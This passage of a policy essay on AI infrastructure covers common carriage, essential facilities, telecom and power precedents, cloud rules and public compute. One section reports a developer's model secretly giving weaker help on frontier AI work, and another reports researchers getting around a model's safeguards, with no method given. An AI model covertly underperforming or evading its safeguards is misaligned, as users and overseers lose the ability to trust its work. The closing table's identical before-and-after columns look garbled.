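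The clause only partly supports the argument that separation is easier to enforce. Inspectors did not need to compare thousands of freight bills, but the courts spent forty years deciding what counted as an interest. The 1984 breakup of AT&T was a much clearer separation because it split the company itself, although the new local companies still filed hundreds of requests for exceptions to the limits on their business.

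An AI version of the rule would have to specify from the start whether it covers partial ownership. Google owns both a cloud business and a model laboratory, so any serious rule would cover it. Amazon owns only part of Anthropic, and Microsoft only part of OpenAI. The 1909 reading would allow both arrangements. A strict rule would make Amazon either sell its stake or stop hosting Claude. That would end the conflict of interest, but it would also remove one of the few sources of money large enough to pay for a new frontier laboratory.

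### When a court can order access

Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a court can sometimes order a monopolist to share something its rivals cannot do without, even if no regulator has imposed a duty to serve.

Otter Tail, an electricity company in Minnesota and the Dakotas, refused to sell wholesale power to towns that wanted to run their own electricity systems. It also refused to carry other suppliers' power to them over its lines. The Supreme Court ruled against it by four votes to three in *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), without using the term "essential facility".

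A federal appeals court set out the usual test in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls and needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. The court required four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. Providing the facility is feasible.

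The Supreme Court cast doubt on the essential facilities doctrine in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about a telephone company that filled its rivals' orders late. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote, "We have never recognized such a doctrine", though he did not reject it. He argued that forced sharing can discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing, and that judges are poorly suited to setting prices and terms. He also saw no need for the doctrine where a regulator can already order access.

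If a laboratory sued a cloud provider that has its own models, it would probably fail at the first step, proving a monopoly. American courts rarely find that a company with less than half of a market has a monopoly, and Amazon, the largest provider, has 26%. The second step would also be difficult because the laboratory could go to another provider, even though it could not build a data centre network itself. SpaceX's recent entry also shows that a rich company can still build such a network.

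An outright refusal would easily satisfy the third step, but a clever provider would offer late delivery or older chips instead. At the fourth, the provider could say the shortage left it with no chips to spare. The laboratory's best argument is that the provider already rents the same chips to the public. *Trinko* distinguished *Otter Tail* on similar grounds, because Otter Tail was already carrying power for other customers. Even so, imposing a duty to serve on cloud providers will almost certainly require a new law. Legislators would not have to show a monopoly, since *Munn* upheld regulation of nine competing firms.

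### What happened when companies had to share

#### Bell's patents

In 1956 the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, including those on the transistor, free of charge. Bell kept its monopoly and continued to buy most of its equipment from its own manufacturer.

Martin Watzinger and three co-authors (2020) compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents from other companies. Other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% in the first five years, mostly because of young and small firms. All of the increase came from fields other than telephone equipment. A small company could use Bell's inventions in a computer or a hearing aid, but a better telephone switch had hardly any buyers except Bell.

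Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later studied the 1984 breakup, which ended that arrangement. Telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by about 19%, and companies unconnected to Bell accounted for the growth. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and other things also changed in the 1980s, but the two results together are good evidence that sharing knowledge does little for direct rivals while the owner still controls their access to customers. Forcing a cloud company to publish its model weights might therefore help a hospital software firm much more than a rival laboratory that rents chips from that company.

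#### Local telephone lines and investment

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. By the end of 2004 competitors served nearly a fifth of American lines, mostly by leasing them. Regulators then phased out the cheapest way to lease a complete line, after losing repeatedly in court. AT&T and MCI, the two biggest users of these leases, still depended on the local companies' networks, and in early 2005 they agreed to sell themselves to local telephone companies.

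The best evidence that sharing discourages investment comes from Europe. Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller (2012) studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 countries over ten years. They found that stricter access rules were associated with lower investment, both by the established companies and across the industry. Regulators also granted more access after the established companies had invested more, so an owner who expects this has a good reason to build less.

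Customers may still gain. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven (2015) found that opening British Telecom's lines to competitors increased the number of broadband connections only in the early years but kept improving the quality of service. Competition from cable companies, which had their own networks, raised both.

The investment objection is probably stronger for AI than it was for telephones. Copper lines were decades old when competitors gained access to them, whereas chips last about five years, so a rule that made chips less profitable would affect the next purchase almost immediately. But cloud companies build data centres to rent them out, so a duty to rent on equal terms, at a price the company chooses, would burden them much less than the 1996 Act burdened telephone companies. The objection is strongest when the regulator also sets a low price.

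#### Power lines

Also in 1996, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 888, which opened the country's transmission lines to competing power producers. Utilities could keep both their lines and their power stations, but they had to carry other producers' electricity on the same terms as their own. A companion order required utilities to separate the staff who ran the lines from the staff who sold the power.

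In 1999, FERC reported continuing discrimination and urged utilities to let independent regional operators run their lines. In 2007, it issued Order 890, which tightened the rules on how utilities calculated the spare capacity on their own lines. A utility that underestimated this capacity could keep a competitor out without refusing a request.

Steve Cicala (2022) studied American regions that switched from having utilities decide which power stations to run to having markets decide, usually under an independent operator. Production costs fell by about 5%, as cheaper power stations ran more and utilities traded more with their neighbours. The study measured the effect of the markets, not of Order 888, but it suggests an arrangement between neutrality and full separation, in which a cloud company could keep its data centres and its laboratory while an independent operator ran the queue for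 chips. This would be harder than running an electricity market, because chip time is much less uniform than electricity.

### The rules for cloud and AI now

The European Union has gone furthest on switching between cloud providers with its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. It can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027, it may charge the customer no more than the move costs it, and after that it may not charge for the move at all. A customer who uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay for moving data between them.

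Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped their fees for departing customers in early 2024, before the Act applied. Under the Act, a developer that switches providers can take its own data but has no right to take the old provider's model.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter switching rules for some custom-made services and smaller providers. The same month it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Gatekeeper status would give them further duties towards rivals and customers.

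Britain has relied more on promises. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a 21-month investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. Amazon and Microsoft took as much as 70% of British customers' cloud spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. The investigators were concerned about barriers to switching and about Microsoft's software licences. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them.

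On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue strategic market status investigations into cloud infrastructure for now (Macfarlanes, *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*). It accepted commitments from both companies on interoperability and on fees for moving data out, but Tech Policy Press notes that these are non-binding. The board chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead, starting in May (Computer Weekly, *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*).

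AI played little part in these decisions. The investigators thought its influence on cloud competition was still limited in 2025 but expected it to grow as cloud companies and model developers integrated more closely, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance*.

No US federal law requires cloud companies or AI laboratories to serve all comers. The nearest equivalent on the internet was net neutrality, which required broadband companies to treat all traffic alike. A federal appeals court struck down the latest version in January 2025.

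### Anthropic's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page safety document. In one paragraph, Anthropic said the model would give weaker help to people doing frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the original wording, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Requests about hacking or biology, by contrast, went openly to a less capable model.

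Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. After researchers protested for a day, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Fortune (2026) reports that flagged requests now go to the older Opus 4.8 and that developers who use the API get a reason. But Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* notes that Anthropic ended only the secrecy and kept the restriction.

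Common carriage rules would have prohibited the original policy. A carrier can refuse dangerous goods, but it cannot accept a parcel at full price and secretly deliver only half. The revised policy meets the duty to give customers notice but not the duty to serve them on equal terms, because Anthropic's terms of service ban customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a common carrier cannot refuse a customer for being a competitor.

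The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company also worries about speeding up other developers whose systems pose similar risks but may lack comparable safeguards. A duty to serve with a safety exception could let Anthropic refuse such developers, but it would have to show that their safeguards were worse than its own. A laboratory with equally good safeguards would get access.

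Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while restricting others' use. He proposed instead that the leading laboratory give up that use while everyone else keeps it. Equal treatment would require only that Anthropic either open the model to everyone's frontier research or close it to everyone's, including its own.

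Enforcement would be difficult, as it was with spare capacity on power lines. A user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model was unable to do better or the company was limiting it. An inspector could check by sending identical requests to the public service and to a copy without the limits, but would need access to Anthropic's internal systems. The essential-facilities test would not have helped, because researchers could use several other models of similar quality.

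### The June order

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model offered to selected partners with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned the next day.

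The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says its tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in ordinary coding.

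The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department can send a company a private letter that immediately requires a licence for certain exports, and it has often done this for chips bound for China. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The government did not publish the order or its reasons for it, according to Just Security. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks.

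A duty to serve would not have stopped the order, because a common carrier has to obey the government too. It might have helped Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic would have had to show that serving them separately was not feasible, and a regulator might have told it to prepare for separate service in advance. That would mean identity checks on a service that had reached hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Business customers would have needed checks too, because the order could reach foreign employees whose software used the model automatically, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns.

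Interoperability would have been more useful that evening. Opus 4.8 and other companies' models were still available, so a customer whose software could use any of them would have kept working with some loss of quality. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their data-handling rules and customer commitments before changing models, so even a common API would not make the switch instant.

The customers' main problem was that the government could cut off a service without publishing its reasons or holding a hearing. American law gives electricity customers with unpaid bills more protection than that. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a city-owned utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before disconnecting them. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Its users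 had asked for similar openness two days before the order.

Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its own models. There is no public evidence that Amazon reported the weakness to hurt a competitor, and its stake in Anthropic gave it a reason not to. Under structural separation, Amazon could still have tested a model it hosted, but it would not have owned a stake in Anthropic or sold competing models.

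## Public options: publicly owned compute and models

A public option is a publicly provided service that exists beside private ones. For AI, a government can rent out chip time or train a model itself instead of ordering Amazon or Anthropic to serve everyone. Read's *What if the Post Office had its own A.I. model?* compares this to the US Postal Service, which competes with UPS and FedEx.

Suppose a town's two private swimming pools are expensive and turn away school groups. The council could cap the entrance fee (price regulation), give families vouchers to spend at the pools (a subsidy), buy both pools (nationalisation), or open a third pool itself (a public option).

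The Roosevelt Institute (2026) uses a wider definition that covers any direct government involvement in providing a good or service. The narrower definition is more useful for AI, because several programmes that people call public compute use privately owned chips.

The council's pool can admit the school groups and act as a yardstick. If it breaks even at £5 a swim, residents will ask why the private pools charge £12. One well-run pool with published accounts is enough for that comparison, but the council would need a lot of spare capacity to take enough customers to force the private pools to cut their prices.

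### The Tennessee Valley Authority

In 1932 Franklin Roosevelt campaigned for publicly owned power projects as a yardstick for private electricity rates. In May 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and sold their power, giving priority to towns and cooperatives. Only about 3% of farms in the valley had electricity at the time, because private companies saw little profit in running lines to them.

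TVA had its local distributors charge households 3 cents a kilowatt-hour for the first 50 kilowatt-hours each month and less for any beyond that. A household using 50 kilowatt-hours, roughly the national average, paid $1.50, compared with about $2.75 at the average American price. Commonwealth & Southern, the holding company that owned the neighbouring private utilities, soon offered its customers lower rates if they used more.

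The average price for American households fell from about 5.5 cents in 1933 to 3.8 cents in 1940, including in places far from any TVA line, so TVA cannot explain all of the drop in rates nearby. William Emmons (1993) studied private utilities in this period and attributed lower household rates more to public competition and the break-up of the holding companies than to the state commissions. This fits Stigler and Friedland's finding that the commissions had no significant effect.

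The private companies said the yardstick was rigged. TVA borrowed cheaply and paid no federal income tax. Its dams also controlled floods and kept the river navigable, so somebody had to decide how much of each dam's cost to assign to electricity, and assigning less made the power look cheaper.

A public data centre would raise the same complaint about borrowing. The hypothetical chip owner in the section on utilities had to charge $2.54 per chip-hour to earn a 9% return. A government that could borrow at 4% could charge $2.22, which is 13% less, even if it ran the chips no better. A fair yardstick would therefore be the price the government would charge if it had a private company's cost of capital.

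TVA also stopped being a public option in much of its territory. In 1939 Commonwealth & Southern sold its Tennessee electricity business to TVA and local public systems for $78.6 million. Households there kept the low rates but no longer had a private supplier's rates to compare them with.

#### Public and private electricity companies

Studies have not found public electricity companies to be generally wasteful. Scott Atkinson and Robert Halvorsen (1986) compared 123 private and 30 public utilities using 1970 data and found them equally efficient. Sam Peltzman (1971) found that public companies tended to charge less. Some of that difference comes from tax exemptions and access to cheap federal hydropower.

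John Kwoka (2005) found that private utilities generated power more cheaply, while public ones delivered it to customers at lower cost. He suggested that public owners do better where quality is hard to write into a contract. If that carries over to AI, a government might be better at helping schools and small charities use a model than at running 100,000 chips, although nobody has tested this.

Competition seems to affect costs more than ownership does. In the power plant study discussed earlier, Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram found that private plants in states that introduced markets cut their non-fuel costs by 6–12% relative to publicly and cooperatively owned plants, which faced little pressure to change. A public compute provider with a guaranteed budget and no paying customers would face even less pressure.

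### What governments have built

#### United States

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and has more than 25 private partners. In September 2026 the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

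None of the $35 million pays for new chips, as GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes. Federal and university centres and companies provide the computing. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) puts total capacity at 3.77 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second). This is only a rough guide, because it could equal about 1,900 or about 3,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the calculations. Selected teams can also use thousands of newer chips at a separate NSF facility. The programme still has no permanent basis in law, despite Granted's title. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill this year that would provide one, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

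California's plan for a cluster called CalCompute first appeared in SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 after OpenAI lobbied against it (Salvaggio 2026, *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*). A 2025 law revived the idea, but it only calls for a group of experts to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, if the legislature funds the work.

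#### Europe

The European Union is setting up 19 AI factories, some running and others under construction. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, owns most of the supercomputers they use, either outright or jointly with the host. The largest is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

The planned gigafactories would be much bigger: Germany's research ministry describes them as data centres with over 100,000 AI processors, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). The EU wants up to seven and hopes to combine as much as €10 billion of European and national money with at least €20 billion from private investors. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* reports that 18 of the 27 member states have pledged about €3 billion between them. The Dutch government said it had no room in its budget.

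Public money can cover at most 35% of a gigafactory, and the EU and participating countries will spend it on access to the computing power. The consortia that win the bidding will own the sites. In the swimming-pool example, the arrangement is closer to a council helping a company open a pool by booking a third of the lanes in advance. Whether it serves anyone the market leaves out depends on who gets the publicly funded computing power and at what price.

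The Commission has pushed back the deadline for one group of bids to 30 December 2026 and plans to choose the winners in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the delay regrettable and expects the first site to be ready in December 2027, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

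#### Britain, India and Switzerland

Britain's AI Research Resource is small but already running. Its main machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. The government wants the whole resource to be 20 times larger by 2030.

India approved a five-year AI programme in 2024 with a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.2 billion), a little under half of it for computing. By early 2026 it had signed up about 38,000 chips, with another 20,000 promised, and was offering them for around 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the government subsidises their use. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, warn that such schemes can end up subsidising the incumbents. The subsidised price is also a poor basis for comparison because it does not show what a chip-hour cost.

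Switzerland has gone furthest with a public model. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that comes in two sizes and covers more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data. They trained it on up to 4,096 chips of Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000. Training the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $15 million at a hypothetical price of $2.54 per chip-hour.

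#### How they compare

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, Elon Musk's site in Memphis, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If Colossus 2 has as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's fleet had at the end of 2025, it has the equivalent of about 850,000 H100 chips. The actual figure is probably higher because its chips are newer.

| Programme | Who owns the chips | Public money | Capacity | Users | Size relative to Colossus 2 |
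|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Federal centres, universities, companies | $35 million over five years, for operations | About 1,900–3,800 H100s | About 900 research teams and educators so far | Under 0.5% |
| AI factories (EU) | Mostly EuroHPC and host countries | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including other supercomputers | About 24,000 chips at the largest | Researchers, start-ups, small firms | About 3% for the largest |
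| Gigafactories (EU) | Consortia, with mostly private money | Up to €10 billion planned | Over 100,000 chips per site, none built | Companies, researchers, public bodies | 12–30% per site, depending on the chip |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Universities | £225 million for the main machine | 5,448 chips in the main machine | Researchers, start-ups | 0.6% |
| IndiaAI | Private cloud companies | $1.2 billion for the whole programme | About 38,000 chips of several kinds | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | Under 5% |
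| CalCompute (California) | Not decided | None for construction | None | Researchers and start-ups, if built | 0% |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | National supercomputing centre | Existing research budgets | Over 10,000 chips in Alps, shared with other science | Anyone, by download | About 1% |

The capacity listed as already running adds up to about a tenth of Colossus 2's. This total leaves out the smaller AI factories but overstates India's capacity by counting some slower chips as H100s.

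### The case for public AI

People who want governments and nonprofits to build AI often call their movement public AI. Davies and Vipra summarise the three criteria of the Public AI network, one of the movement's main groups: everyone should have affordable access to the capabilities they need for public life, the public should have ultimate control over development, and the goods that public AI produces should stay public permanently so that others can safely build on them.

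Apertus does well on permanence because its weights are already public. Its developers answer to public institutions, though not directly to voters. Access is weaker because people still need hardware to run the model. NAIRR does better on access for researchers but offers nothing to most of the public, although it does require users to publish their results.

B Cavello told Mother Jones that the movement wants to distribute capabilities so that the big companies "aren't the only players in town". Competing with them on revenue is not the main aim. Public computing would also allow research that a company has little reason to pay for or publish. Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* gives the example of the nonprofit EleutherAI, which built models from scratch to study how to stop a model from giving instructions for bioweapons. Even the best-equipped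 universities usually have only a few hundred advanced chips.

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) want a public option instead of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of the AI companies' shares. They share the worry that a stake would bias the government towards the companies, and think a public model would give private ones a "competitive baseline". They would use taxes to share the wealth. They admit that the public model Apertus does not seriously compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models on benchmarks, but say it is far ahead on transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright.

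Apertus can serve as a yardstick for private companies even if few people use it. A group of universities documented its training data, so a company can no longer say that this is impossible for a large model. However, the comparison doesn't put pressure on anyone's prices.

Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) goes further, proposing that the government turn the two companies into national laboratories, but only if they fail financially. This would rescue existing organisations rather than create a new competitor, although the result would be a public option if Google and others stayed private.

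### The dispute over Ezra Klein's proposal

The columnist Ezra Klein proposed a public agenda for AI in the New York Times on 31 May 2026. According to a summary written by Claude in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), he called for a publicly controlled frontier model, cheaper compute for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, and guaranteed purchases of AI tools that solve public problems. His example of successful public investment was the Protein Data Bank, a publicly funded archive that made it possible for AI to predict protein structures.

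Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied a week later in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He said a government model would be out of date before it was finished, and that the government would have to outbid the richest companies in history for engineers and chips. He also said that powerful legislators would decide where the data centres went, and that whoever held the White House could influence which sources the model relied on.

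The two sides agree more about data than about models, and their main dispute is over frontier models. Nighohossian concedes that government is good at collecting and distributing data, which is what the Protein Data Bank does. A public dataset also avoids most of his objections, since it needs few chips and lasts for decades.

#### Staff and speed

Glenn Lockwood, who has built supercomputers for government laboratories and industry, makes a more technical version of this case in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He is responding to a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper proposing that the US government own every layer from cloud to models. He thinks staffing is the biggest obstacle, because leading AI engineers would have to earn more than the president, and money alone would not make them accept slow decisions and little authority.

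Lockwood's examples of Oak Ridge and Los Alamos suggest a partial answer. Contractors run these national laboratories, so their staff are not subject to civil-service pay scales. He would build on such partnerships instead of having the government do everything itself. The laboratories still cannot match OpenAI's pay, but a public option needs only a few hundred capable people, who don't have to be the most famous in the field.

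He also challenged the government to train a trillion-parameter model to completion on a laboratory supercomputer, rather than run a few training steps and publish a paper. Apertus partly meets this challenge. It was trained to completion on a public machine, but it has 70 billion parameters, about a fourteenth of what he asked for.

He also complains that data centres could sit idle whenever Congress fails to pass a budget. The federal government shut down for 43 days in late 2025. If 25,000 chips sat unused for that long, at the invented example's cost of $15,600 per chip per year, the waste would be about $46 million. TVA avoids this problem because it gets its money from power customers rather than from annual votes in Congress. A public data centre that charged for at least some of its capacity could do the same.

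The objection about speed applies most strongly to a government that trains its own frontier model. Because open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, a public provider could start from the best published weights, adapt them and focus on running them well. This would save most of the training cost. But the provider would depend on other developers to keep publishing and would inherit whatever they had put into the training data, which Apertus was meant to avoid.

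#### The same suppliers

A public data centre buys from the companies whose power it is supposed to reduce. The EU signed letters of intent with the American chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help gigafactory bidders get hardware. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that a project meant to rival the United States will still use American chips. Lockwood makes a similar point about the designers' shared dependence on TSMC.

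Public ownership still gives some protection. Chips that a government has already installed keep working if a supplier later refuses to sell more, whereas a cloud company can close an account within hours. The protection weakens as the chips age, and after about five years the government needs to buy from the suppliers again.

Sanders and Schneier distinguish public AI from "sovereign AI", the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure, because sovereign AI projects can receive public money without giving the public any control. The gigafactories carry this risk, since a European consortium could take the subsidy, fill its data centres with Nvidia chips and rent most of them to the highest bidders.

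#### Political control

A public model would give politicians a direct way to influence what millions of people read. President Trump has twice intervened in the leadership of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. In 2020 he removed its chairman over a plan to outsource technology jobs, and TVA dropped the plan. In 2025 he dismissed enough directors to leave the board without a quorum for months.

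Defenders reply that private models also face political pressure. The Economic Security Project describes how the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and how OpenAI then accepted the "any lawful purpose" terms for military use that Anthropic had refused. The June order against Anthropic's best models is another example.

This reply shows that private ownership is not enough protection, but a government would still find it easier to direct its own laboratory than somebody else's. It would need no contested legal authority and might not have to tell anyone. Publishing the weights would help, because users could compare each version with the last and keep the old one if they disliked the changes. Having universities in several states each run their own copy would also help. Neither measure would stop a government from cutting the budget.

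### How large a public option would have to be

#### Research access

Researchers do not need the largest cluster in the world. In January 2026, Ellen Zegura of the NSF said the agency would not be able to afford the largest systems but had to stay close enough in scale that an idea tested on its machines could later work at full scale (FedScoop, *NSF's AI agenda*).

Suppose 1,000 teams each need 100 chips for three months of the year. If their work is evenly spread, they need 25,000 chips in total, about the size of JUPITER. At $15,600 per chip per year, that would cost $390 million a year. The federal task force that designed NAIRR recommended a similar amount in 2023, $2.6 billion over six years. NAIRR's operations centre gets $7 million a year, plus donated and existing computing. The NSF is also putting $100 million into regional hubs, whose members must supply most of the computing.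 Research access is therefore affordable for a rich country, but the United States hasn't paid for it yet.

#### A price yardstick

A public provider that serves only as a yardstick for costs could also be fairly small. It would need current chips, paying customers and published accounts, and it would have to be large enough to buy on roughly the same terms as a private cloud company. A few tens of thousands of chips would probably be enough. A regulator could use the provider's figures to check what private companies say about their costs, a check that rate commissions have always lacked.

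Pushing prices down by competition takes much more. When every private data centre is full, extra public supply lowers the price by roughly

percentage fall in price = percentage added to supply / price elasticity of demand

where the elasticity is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, a 10% price cut takes 10% more compute. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, so that means 2 million more, over twice the estimate for Colossus 2 and probably at least $50 billion of equipment. NAIRR's capacity would lower the price by about 0.02%.

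Even $50 billion might not lower the general price of compute until chip factories expand. If TSMC is already making all the chips it can, every chip the government buys is one that a private company does not get, and total supply stays the same. The public option could still give its chips to people who would otherwise be left out. It would also have to keep growing to maintain its share. World capacity has been doubling about every seven months, so a public provider that started with 10% and added nothing would have about 3% a year later. TVA had an easier task, because a dam it finished in 1936 still produces power.

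A smaller public provider could have more effect if it concentrated on one market. A few thousand chips running open models for hospitals could greatly reduce what hospitals pay, especially if private companies charge hospitals more than other customers.

#### Independence

If independence means that essential services keep working when a foreign company or government cuts off their access to AI, a country needs copies of capable open-weight models, enough of its own chips to run them, and staff who have practised switching to them. The number of chips depends on the services, but it is far smaller than frontier training requires. Britain's or Switzerland's existing machines could probably run a model for a limited set of ministries and hospitals, although scientists would lose that computing time.

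Training a replacement is harder. Apertus needed about 6 million chip-hours, or 25 days on 10,000 chips. A run with 100 times as much computation, roughly the scale of the largest runs in 2025, would take 250 days on 100,000 similar chips. One gigafactory could manage that if its owners gave up most of their other customers during the run. The model would be some way behind the frontier by the time it was finished, which may be acceptable for a reserve but not for a country that wants to lead.

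None of these programmes could achieve independence from the chip suppliers. A country would need its own chip designs and factories and a substitute for ASML's machines, and no budget in the table comes close to paying for them.

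## Which parts of AI infrastructure are common-pool resources

A public computing centre usually gets requests for more chip time than it has, and each research team gains by taking more than its fair share. Fishers and herders have faced the same problem for centuries. A fishery is a common-pool resource, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others and that it is hard to keep people out. The research on fisheries and pastures applies only to the parts of AI infrastructure that have both properties.

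### Hardin's pasture

Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture "open to all". A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the money from selling it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are twenty herdsmen, and one more cow earns $100 but does $300 of damage (the numbers are invented). Its owner gains $100 and loses $15, so he adds the cow. If all twenty do the same, they earn $2,000 and do $6,000 of damage.

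Hardin thought a government could prevent overuse of a resource like a national park either by selling it or by keeping it and rationing entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. People already ration chips in some of these ways. NAIRR, the American research programme, chooses which projects get access, while a cloud company can sell access to whoever pays most. More generally, Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines.

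In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) objected that many of Hardin's readers had assumed nobody owned or managed such resources. Herdsmen can talk to each other and change the rules, unlike the prisoners in separate cells whom game theorists used as a model. In one set of case studies, 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how. These cases show that ruin is not inevitable, but not that three-quarters of all fisheries have rules, because the sample included only groups that other researchers had chosen to write about.

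Hardin described what scholars of the commons call open access, where no rule limits use. He later narrowed his claim, writing in Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin.

A commons needs a community that sets its own rules, so a fishery without rules is a common-pool resource but not a commons. A locked workshop that its members run together is a commons, but it isn't a common-pool resource because they can easily keep strangers out.

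### A game with eight players

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, took the problem into a laboratory. In each round, eight players each received a number of tokens to split between two investments. One paid a safe return of 5 per token. The other was a shared resource that paid the group

23X − 0.25X²

where X is the number of tokens all eight players put into it. The players divided this total in proportion to their tokens, so each token earned 23 − 0.25X. The more they invested, the less each token earned.

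Compared with leaving everything in the safe investment, the group's gain is 18X − 0.25X², which peaks at 324 when X = 36. Suppose the players have reached that point, with four investing 5 tokens each and four investing 4. If one of those investing 4 moves another token into the shared resource, his income from it rises by 12.75 and he gives up only 5 from the safe investment, while the other seven players lose 8 between them.

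Self-interested players stop only when nobody can gain by moving another token, which happens when each has invested 8. Total investment X is then 64, and the group gains 128, about 40% of the maximum. At X = 72, the shared resource pays no more than the safe investment, so the group gains nothing.

The same calculation for n players gives

share of the best gain = 4n / (n + 1)²

Two players would together get 89% of the best possible gain, five would get 56% and a hundred would get 4%. So two companies sharing a resource may do well enough without an agreement, but a hundred would lose nearly all of the gain.

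The laboratory results depended on whether the players could talk and who chose the fines. The results are average gains as a percentage of the maximum possible, in the version with 25 tokens per player.

| What the players could do | Before fines and fees | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine anyone | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
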